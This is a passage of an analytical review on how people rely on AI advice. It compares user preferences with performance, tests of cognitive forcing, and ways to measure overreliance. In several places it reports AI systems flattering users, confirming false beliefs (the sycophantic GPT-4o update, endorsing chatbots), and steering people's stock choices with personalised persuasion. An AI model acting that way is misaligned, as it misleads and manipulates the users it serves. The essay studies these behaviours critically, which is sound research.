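Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the assistant disagreed, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They accept that some paternalism remains, because defaults and labels still steer people. Their answer is fairly convincing for users who opt in, since someone who asks for a coach has asked to be challenged.

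Making the mode optional also limits what it can achieve. The users in the Claude study who repeatedly asked for confirmation of a conspiracy may be among the least likely to request a coach, and those who did could overrule it whenever it disagreed. A company could reach them only by changing the default assistant, and the objection applies much more strongly to that change.

The objection that a company is overriding its users' preferences is stronger for some changes than for others. An assistant that keeps a carbon monoxide warning in a short answer about generators overrides very little, since someone who asks for brevity presumably still wants to know that a generator could kill them. Refusing to confirm a false belief also leaves users free to decide what they value. The objection is stronger when an assistant steers someone towards staying in a relationship or leaving a job, because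 the right choice depends on priorities that the user is entitled to set.

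## How far the dissociation holds across tasks

Whether a company should override its users' preferences depends partly on how often those preferences lead users to worse results, which varied by task in the main experiments. The last row of the table comes from *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which people bargained with help from an AI.

| Experiment | What varied | Performance measure | Rating measure | Kind of evidence | Result |
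|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues in 2020, fat in meals | Example plates or ingredient lists | Errors caught, accuracy | Trust, preferred AI | Averages and direct choice | Inversion on wrong advice, decoupling overall |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews and LSAT questions | Confidence figure with or without an explanation | Accuracy | Usefulness | Averages | Decoupling, not tested for significance |
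| Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, replacing ingredients | Simple explanations or forcing | Errors caught, accuracy | Trust, willingness to use, complexity | Averages and correlations | Inversion for complexity on wrong advice, otherwise unclear |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Highlighted or written path | Overreliance | Credits given up | Direct choice, by other people | Agreement |
| Ghosh and colleagues, online study of AI plans | Questions about the plan | Overreliance | Helpfulness | Averages | Decoupling |
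| Ghosh and colleagues, interviews | The same questions | Overreliance in the online study | Favourite version | Direct choice | Agreement, 12 people |
| Mozannar and colleagues, Python tasks | AI model | Time per task | Helpfulness, code accepted | Averages | Possible inversion between two models |
| Becker and colleagues, open-source projects | AI allowed or not | Time per task | Estimated time saved | Average estimate | Benefit misjudged, preference not tested |
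| Balepur and colleagues, maths and trivia | Two plans per question | Accuracy and speed | Choice before use | Direct choice | Decoupling |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | Endorsing or critical reply | Match with the forum's verdict | Quality, willingness to return | Averages | Inversion |
| Bo and colleagues, debugging | More or less sycophantic chatbot | Errors repaired | Helpfulness, enjoyment | Averages, same people | Decoupling, 24 people |
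| Naveed and Fain, chatbot personas | Instructions to agree or be objective | The model's accuracy under pressure | Respect, satisfaction | Averages | Inversion, but not for users' own performance |
| Liang and colleagues, shopping | Training on immediate or hindsight ratings | Value of the purchase | Rating before and after the outcome | Averages | Decoupling before, agreement after |
| Zhu and colleagues, bargaining | Adviser, coach or delegate | Group gains | Preferred mode | Direct choice | Possible inversion |

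The best-supported inversions are for ingredient lists and for replies that endorse the user, and both concern wrong advice. The nutrition experiment had few cases per person, but its result was replicated. The conflict experiments had large samples.

The table can't show how common each result is, because experiments that find a mismatch probably attract more attention than those that don't. In Nielsen and Levy's broader collection of interface studies, the design users preferred was also the one they performed better with about three-quarters of the time, but there is no comparable count for AI advice.

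### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

In many of these experiments, users preferred a design that either took less work or agreed with them. In Zhu and colleagues' study, however, most people did not want the option that took the least work, even though it also seemed to give the best results.

Three players each started with 10 chips in each of four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. Suppose red chips are worth 80 cents to one player and 30 cents to another, and blue chips the reverse. If the first player gives the second four blue chips for four red ones, each gains $2. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. Players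 kept whatever they gained over the starting value of their chips.

Gemini 2.5 Flash helped players in one of three ways. As an adviser, it recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. Players could also act without the AI on any turn, and they couldn't see whether the others had used it.

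The final sample was 243 people in 81 groups. Each group played three games, one per mode, in random order. Participants earned $10 plus a bonus that averaged $4.50. In the table, group gains are a share of the most the group could have earned. The figure without AI comes from an earlier experiment.

| Mode | Offers made with AI | Group gains | Difference from no AI | Preferred for future games |
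|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 55% | 54.3% | +0.6 points (p = .89) | 44% |
| Coach | 43% | 56.3% | +2.6 points (p = .51) | 15% |
| Delegate | 49% | 62.1% | +8.4 points (p = .03) | 19% |
| No AI | – | 53.7% | – | 21% |

People clearly preferred the adviser to the delegate (107 against 47), but the delegate's performance advantage is less certain. The abstract calls the gain significant, but its p-value rises to .10 after correction for the three comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also point to positive estimates for individual players, but these are the same result in other units. The group gain of 0.084 is the sum of three average individual gains of 0.028, and dividing 0.028 by the share of players who used the delegate gives their third estimate, 0.043.

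A better test would compare the adviser and delegate games of the same 81 groups, which avoids the older baseline. Given the spread of the groups' results, the 7.8-point gap would have a p-value of roughly .02 before any correction. The paper's only direct comparison of the two modes adjusts for how often players and their opponents used the AI, and it shows no significant difference (p = .28). The inversion is therefore plausible but not established.

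It is also unclear why the delegate did better. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people with the adviser ignored its suggestions or made them more cautious. But players submitted unchanged 71% of the offers they requested from the adviser, and the AI-assisted offers that others accepted were almost as valuable in adviser games as in delegate games (3.20 against 3.29 in joint gains per trade). Offers that people made by hand differed more, averaging 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. After multiplying by the number of trades, manual offers account for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between adviser and delegate games.

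The delegate's bolder offers may have improved the bargaining for everyone, although players did not gain significantly more when their opponents used the AI more often. Skilled bargainers may also have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate they couldn't overrule. Time pressure is another possible cause, since the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, leaving players less time to consider the adviser's or coach's comments.

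People may have preferred the adviser because it offered a ready-made move that they could still reject. Zhu and colleagues favour a similar explanation, citing a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output. Someone who only wanted to save effort would have picked the delegate instead of the adviser. One person who chose the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control," but control alone doesn't explain the preference, because the coach also left the final decision to the player and was the least popular mode.

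Choosing the adviser was not necessarily a mistake. Based on the average bonus, access to the delegate gained a player only about 60 cents more per game, and some people would give that up to make their own decisions. In delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer also gained slightly more than those who did (0.218 against 0.201). They may have been better bargainers, but there is no sign that delegating helped the delegator more than the other players. The instructions also deliberately left out how well the AI bargained, so participants had little reason to give up control.

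### Later tests of cognitive forcing

In the 2021 experiment, forcing reduced overreliance in the choice of what to remove by about a third of a standard deviation (d = .36), a smaller effect than its gain in correct answers. Later studies have found weaker effects or none. In the plan-review experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the difference in overreliance between the two questions was small (Cramér's V = .19, on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither question clearly did better than the control. People given the assumptions question changed their minds about whether a draft was ready more often than the control group (V = .12), but this doesn't show that they found the error. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for the task and personal traits.

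Ashktorab and colleagues had people produce written data from source material with an AI that sometimes made things up. Writing their own response before seeing the AI's did not offset the damage from these errors. Participants found the step too much work and relied on the AI more when they no longer had to do it. The researchers suspect that people were compensating for the earlier effort. If so, requiring the step only some of the time would be counterproductive. But the step may instead have been limiting their reliance while it was in place. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing these participants with people who had never had to write first.

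The experiment on psychiatric violence risk also found no benefit from three forcing interventions. Differences in what people knew could explain some of these failures, because a forcing step can only bring out knowledge people already have. In the 2021 experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points among people given simple explanations, so forcing had a lot of room to improve it. But if people could solve only 15% of wrong-advice cases alone and 8% with the AI, removing all of the AI's influence would raise accuracy by only 7 points. This explanation needs a direct test, for instance by training some participants in the task beforehand.

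### Trust and reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low". A strong link would make the dissociation hard to avoid, because any design that reduced overreliance would probably also lower trust.

The average link between trust and reliance might be weak because a single question about trust would mix trust in competence with other kinds of trust that may not affect decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking to a chatbot. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance (standardised coefficient .21, p = .04). People's initial decision was a much stronger predictor of their final one (.48).

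Trust was also related to what people checked in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). People with higher trust scores used the AI's explanations more often (r = .26) and the underlying evidence less often (r = −.29). Both correlations are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation.

The link between people's attitudes to an aid and their reliance on it may change with experience. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people doing an X-ray screening task received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Among those who used the advice, people who liked the automation more than the human shifted their reliance towards it during the first half of the task. Later, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to reliance. This fits the earlier studies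 cited in *Adjust for Trust*, in which a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI. In that paper's own experiment, however, trust ratings from the previous problem did predict reliance.

People can also rely heavily on an AI they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for hallucinations and shallow reasoning but still turned to it, partly because they faced fewer social barriers than when asking a human expert. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, which suggest a possible reason for the mismatch between trust and reliance but don't measure its size.

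### Studies with professionals

The studies of dermatologists, other doctors and experienced developers provide little evidence about whether experts dislike forcing, because none had professionals use both a demanding design and an easier one and then choose between them. Doctors may value a prompt to look for a flaw if they can recognise it quickly, or resent the prompt if they always look anyway. Time pressure at work could also make a 30-second delay much less acceptable to professionals than it was to online workers paid for a 15-minute task.

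### Conditions that may decide the outcome

The AI's error rate most directly affects whether the dissociation holds. At the 2021 rates of gain and loss, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. Below that rate, people who prefer the simple interface are choosing the more accurate design, so an inversion found with an unreliable AI may become agreement between preference and performance as the AI improves. The threshold is only a rough guide, because people's reliance on the AI would probably change with its error rate too.

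The time and effort that checking takes probably matter as well. People valued the highlighted path in the mazes, and most interviewees preferred a question about the plan to no question. People may accept extra steps that help them do the work and dislike steps that only delay them. However, the mazes and the interviews involved different tasks, and no experiment in the table compared preferences for a checking aid with preferences for a plain delay.

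Feedback can bring ratings into line with results, as it did for the shoppers who learned whether their purchase was suitable. But when Bansal and colleagues told people after every answer whether they were right, people still rated some explanations as more useful even though these had not made them more accurate. Someone who learns that an answer was wrong still doesn't know whether they would have got it right with another design. Similarly, the bargainers could see what they had earned in each game but not what they would have earned from the same game in another mode.

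The evidence on stakes covers only performance. A larger reward led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the hardest mazes, so higher stakes might reduce the need for forcing by making people check suggestions on their own. Higher stakes could also make people more tolerant of forcing, or less willing to delegate because they would have to answer for the result. Participants in these experiments faced no serious loss, so their preferences may not predict what a surgeon or a lender would choose.

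Letting people compare designs does not reliably remove the mismatch between preference and performance. Participants in the nutrition experiment used both types of explanation and still preferred the one that helped them catch fewer errors, whereas people who chose directly between designs in the maze tasks favoured the better one. How preferences are collected can also affect which design seems to be preferred. In the plan-review research, the combined questions received the highest ratings when separate groups rated different versions. Interviewees, who compared versions but never tried the combined one, preferred the assumptions question.

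### What the statistics can support

Most of these experiments measure average performance better than they explain individuals' ratings. Participants in the nutrition and forcing experiments saw only three wrong suggestions per design. Suppose people's true overreliance averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With three cases each, half the variance in their scores would come from chance, giving the scores a reliability of 50%.

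A single trust question adds more noise. If its reliability is 60%, the correlation in the data will be about

true correlation × √(0.5 × 0.6).

A true correlation of .5 would then appear as .27, or as .35 with 12 wrong-advice cases instead of three. Low correlations between trust and reliance may therefore partly reflect poor measurement. Better scales can be short. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item scale whose scores predicted people's intention to rely on a system and changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was.

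Average ratings can be just as imprecise. In the 2021 experiment, the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about −0.4 to +0.1 points for the effect of forcing on willingness to use the system, so the data establish neither an inversion nor a decoupling.

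## Why satisfaction scores mislead designers and what to measure instead

Surveying more people would make satisfaction scores more precise, but they would still miss most of the benefit of a forcing step. Suppose someone works through 100 cases with an AI that is wrong on 25 of them, and has to wait 30 seconds for each suggestion. The wait helps only when the AI is wrong and the person would otherwise have followed it. At the rates in the 2021 forcing experiment, it would help in four of the 100 cases. Without feedback, users may not notice even those four, because rejecting a wrong suggestion feels much like rejecting a correct one.

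### How an A/B test can favour overreliance

Companies often choose between designs by running an A/B test, in which they give different versions to random groups of users and compare how the groups respond. OpenAI relied partly on such a test before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The table shows the results a test would produce if users behaved like the participants in Buçinca et al. (2021).

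| Measure | Simple explainable AI | Cognitive forcing | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use frequently (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.62 | Simple |
| Suggestions accepted | 70% | 62% | Simple |
| Overreliance | 64% | 48% | Forcing |
| Right ingredient removed | 56% | 57% | Neither |

The gap in willingness to use the system was not significant in the experiment. But a company testing each design on several thousand users would easily detect a gap of that size if it is real, so even a mild dislike could determine which design wins the test. Retention, the share of users who keep using a product, would also be higher for the simple design if people abandon slower tools.

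Based on the published averages, people with simple explanations followed about 54 correct suggestions and 16 wrong ones per 100 cases, while people with forcing followed about 50 and 12. A company that treats acceptance as a sign of success would count the drop of eight acceptances against forcing, although half of the drop came from wrong suggestions.

The simple design may still be the better choice when the AI is rarely wrong. But it could get higher satisfaction and acceptance scores at any error rate, because neither score measures whether the AI's suggestions were right.

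### What it costs to avoid an error

If a forcing step adds *t* minutes to each case, the AI is wrong on a share *w* of cases, and overreliance falls by *d*, then

minutes per wrong suggestion avoided = *t* ÷ (*w* × *d*).

A 30-second wait over 100 cases takes 50 minutes. The table shows what those minutes would achieve if overreliance fell from 64% to 48%.

| AI's error rate | Wrong suggestions followed without the wait | With the wait | Avoided | Minutes for each |
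|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 62.5 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. It uses averages for whole categories of design, although only one of the three forcing designs had a 30-second wait. The AI in the experiment was wrong on 25% of cases, and people might rely differently on one that is wrong on 5%. Some of the waiting time may also be useful, because people can start working out their own answer.

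However, based on the 2021 averages, 50 minutes of waiting would yield only about one extra right answer. People with forcing would accept four fewer wrong suggestions, but they also seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. For someone whose time is worth $40 an hour, avoiding one wrong suggestion costs about $8 in waiting time at the higher error rate and $42 at the lower one. Either amount is small compared with the harm of a missed melanoma, but large compared with that of a slightly worse lunch.

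A fast interface can therefore get high ratings despite causing harm, but low ratings for a slow one can also accurately reflect the time it takes. Users who complain about the wait are right about the 50 minutes, even if they don't know about the four errors. A designer who dismisses their complaints as laziness could end up imposing a step that isn't worth the extra time.

Designers can also use complaints about time to improve a design. In the earlier example of selective forcing, the AI was wrong on 10% of cases, and 80% of its errors were in the 20% of cases that the software marked as doubtful. Assuming the same fall in overreliance, making users wait on every case would take about 31 minutes per wrong suggestion avoided. Making them wait only on doubtful cases would take about 8 minutes and provide 80% of the benefit.

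### The adoption argument

Even a worthwhile forcing step helps only the people who keep using it. Buçinca and colleagues warn that systems with forcing may find fewer users because people will resist them. A rough way to include this is

benefit per person offered the tool = benefit per user × share who keep using it.

Suppose a strict design avoids four wrong suggestions per 100 cases and a milder one avoids two. If 40% of people keep using the strict design and 90% keep using the milder one, the strict design avoids an average of 1.6 wrong suggestions per 100 cases across everyone, and the milder one avoids 1.8. The strict design does better only if it keeps more than half as many users as the milder one.

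This calculation assumes that people who leave switch to an interface with no forcing. If they stop using AI altogether, they lose its correct suggestions. In the 2021 experiment, people without AI removed the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with 57% for people with forcing, so driving users away could do more harm than forcing prevents.

The argument is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and could not show who would still be using the system a month later. A rating gap of 0.16 points is little help in predicting this. Where an employer makes the tool compulsory, few people can stop using it, and the concern is whether they do the step properly or click through it.

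### What people can report about their own preferences

Asking users more detailed questions may not be enough, because people don't always know what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to choose which email in each pair they would rather have AI help with. The 16 emails varied in how urgent they were, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was, and whether the request was routine.

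Effort was the only factor that significantly predicted people's choices (correlation .60), while urgency's correlation was about zero. Yet when people ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first on average. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their comments at the end, so they may have remembered it as more influential than it was.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices. Weights based on people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of them correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on people's behaviour 61.3%. The behavioural weights correctly predicted 27 more of the 750 comparisons than the stated weights did.

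The paper calls this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency and effort were almost tied in the stated rankings (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18), but the stated-preference rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The researchers also appear to have derived the behavioural weights from the same comparisons they then predicted, which gives those weights an advantage. With only 16 emails, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of urgency. It shows that people can misreport the reasons for a preference, but it doesn't show that they prefer help that works badly, because nobody in the study used a writing assistant.

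People's preferences can depend on when a designer asks. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option, and people most often picked it as the one they would ask (40%, against 31% for the chatbot that matched their values in both its recommendation and its reasons).

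That lead disappeared when people chose an adviser for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment. Relative preference shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the chatbot that matched both their values and the favoured option, and no chatbot was clearly ahead. People also became less willing to use any of the chatbots as the AI's role grew. They declined all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the AI, and in 38% when it would act for them.

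The comparison between consulting and acting is more convincing because it used the same six tasks. People could read the chatbots' replies only in the first part, and only the second part let them decline, so Park and colleagues do not attribute the shift in the preferred adviser to the AI's greater autonomy alone. The safest course for a designer is to ask people about the role the assistant will actually have, since those who like its sample replies may not want it to act.

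Ratings can also stay the same while decisions change. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their values and personal circumstances, such as their job or household income.

With these personal arguments, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them, and they tended to move closer to the AI's ranking. But people's ratings of the AI did not detectably differ on any of the seven measures, including its correctness, its likeability and their willingness to return. A company that watched only those ratings would have missed that the new version was steering people's choices.

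The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so the ratings may have moved slightly. Personal arguments changed how people ranked the stocks, but their stated likelihood of investing in the AI's favourite, relative to its least favourite, rose by almost the same amount with those arguments (27.6 points) as without them (27.4 points). The stocks had no correct order, so nobody can say whether people chose worse.

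However, people who heard personal arguments did say the AI had influenced them more. A question about influence may therefore detect something that questions about quality and trust miss, although it cannot show whether the influence was good.

### Counting both kinds of error

The simplest improvement is to report overreliance and underreliance separately. When people give an initial answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, researchers can also count how often they respond correctly to a disagreement. Casolin and colleagues describe two such measures:

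relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show why designers need both. They analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 data sets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

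Correct advice contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrong advice in 13%. Per 100 cases, people lost about 14 right answers by rejecting correct advice and fewer than 3 by accepting wrong advice (overreliance). A designer who measured only overreliance would have missed the larger loss.

The same paper tested a method in which a person and the AI answer independently and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. This method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice when the AI was wrong, but 10 points more accurate when it was right. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the method was about 4.5 points more accurate overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and an accuracy score would not show this extra work either.

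When a design improves one of the two rates but worsens the other, designers need to know the AI's error rate and decide how much each kind of mistake matters before they can tell whether the design is better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies and found that 10 judged reliance by the final answer, 10 by how people changed their initial answer, and 2 by a different approach, so their figures are not directly comparable. Measures that need an initial answer also have the drawback of changing the task.

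### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice from how willing they are to follow advice in general. Let *H* be the share of correct suggestions a person follows and *F* the share of wrong ones. In the standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

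where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity (*d*′) of zero means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion (*c*) means that they lean towards following it, and a positive one means that they lean towards rejecting it.

The 2021 averages give a *d*′ of about 0.22 for simple explanations and 0.49 for forcing, while *c* rises from −0.47 to −0.20. On this reading, forcing made people warier and also better at distinguishing good advice from bad. The figures are rough because they rely on inferred rates for correct advice and count people who would have found the right ingredient anyway. The disagreements in Berger and colleagues' data give a similar *d*′ of 0.43 but a *c* of +0.63, so those people were too reluctant to switch.

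The theory also gives the criterion that leads to the most right answers on yes-or-no questions:

best *c* = ln(*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)) ÷ *d*′.

With a *d*′ of 0.49 and an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, the best criterion is about −2.2. Someone using it would follow 99% of correct suggestions and 98% of wrong ones. When people are poor at spotting errors and the AI is usually right, reducing overreliance for its own sake makes them less accurate.

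The measure *d*′ has no finite value if someone follows all or none of the suggestions of one kind, which often happens when there are only three wrong-advice cases. A common correction adds half a case to the number followed and one case to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The table applies the correction to the three users from the first section's example.

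| | Correct suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | *d*′ | Corrected *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | Undefined | 0.48 |
| User B | 13 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| User C | 9 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.03 |

User A followed every suggestion, but the correction gives A a fairly good score only because more suggestions were right than wrong. Giving each person more cases with wrong advice would reduce this problem. The formulas also assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow normal curves with equal spread, which designers can rarely check with so few cases.

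### Comparing people with the best possible decisions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each kind of mistake lowers a person's score. They compare that score, *B*, with three others.

- The baseline, *R*₀, is the better of two fixed rules: always follow the AI, or always keep one's own answer.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows which of the two answers is more likely to be right in each case.
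- The constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the ideal decision-maker's score if they have to follow the AI as often as the person did.

The losses are then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀).

Suppose a person and an AI agree on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and are right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40. The AI is right 90% of the time on 20 of these and 30% of the time on the other 20. The AI alone scores 74 and the person alone 66, so the baseline is 74. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the first set of disagreements and the person on the second, and scores 82.

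If the person follows the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, chosen at random, they score 72 on average. The ideal decision-maker would score 78 if they followed it equally often. The person therefore loses 4 points by relying on the AI too much and 6 by relying on it in the wrong cases. These losses are 50% and 75% of the 8 points between baseline and benchmark. They add up to more than 100% because the person did worse than the AI alone. If the person instead followed the AI on a random 20 disagreements, their average score would fall to 70.

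Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People relied on the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which suggests that explanations should show when the AI is likely to fail instead of lowering trust in general. In a study of predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, asking people for their own prediction first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

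The method can also show when an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal combination of the two barely beat the AI alone.

The main difficulty is calculating the benchmark. If every case is different, researchers cannot estimate from the data how likely the AI was to be right on each one. The published analysis treats the actual outcome as something the ideal decision-maker could have known, which sets the benchmark too high and makes bad luck look like poor discrimination. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem. Their method also requires people's unaided answers, and it does not cover tasks where people can combine their own answer with the AI's, such as estimating a price or editing a draft.

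### Planted errors

All of these measures require knowing which suggestions were wrong. In a working product, a designer can plant suggestions with known errors, as experimenters do, and count how many users follow them.

Planting wrong suggestions also means designers have far fewer cases to check. A designer needs about 150 wrong suggestions per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 64% to 48%, or more if each user sees several. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, finding 150 natural errors would mean checking about 3,000 cases per design.

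The result is accurate only to the extent that planted errors resemble real ones. In the 2021 experiment, the list of recognised ingredients offered a clue to every error, but a real system may make errors that leave no clue. Users who discover that some errors are deliberate may also become more suspicious than usual and reject more correct advice. In medicine or lending, the software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

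### Ratings after users see the results

Designers can still ask what people prefer, but they should also ask after users have seen how their decisions turned out. The shoppers in the hindsight experiment changed their ratings once they learned whether their purchase was suitable. The average change,

rating after the outcome − rating before it,

gives some idea of how much the first rating missed.

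To judge a forcing step such as a wait, users also need to know how they would have done without it. A designer could tell them that the wait takes 50 minutes over 100 cases and that people who wait follow 12 wrong suggestions instead of 16, then ask which version they want. Someone who still chooses the faster version has considered both the time saved and the extra wrong suggestions followed, which a designer can't tell from an ordinary satisfaction score.

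These ratings have problems too. Many outcomes arrive months later or never, and people may blame a good suggestion for an unlucky result. The comparison users are given is an average, so it may not describe what a particular person would gain. Its wording could also affect their ratings, since "four fewer errors" and "a quarter fewer errors" can describe the same benefit but may not sound equally worth the wait.
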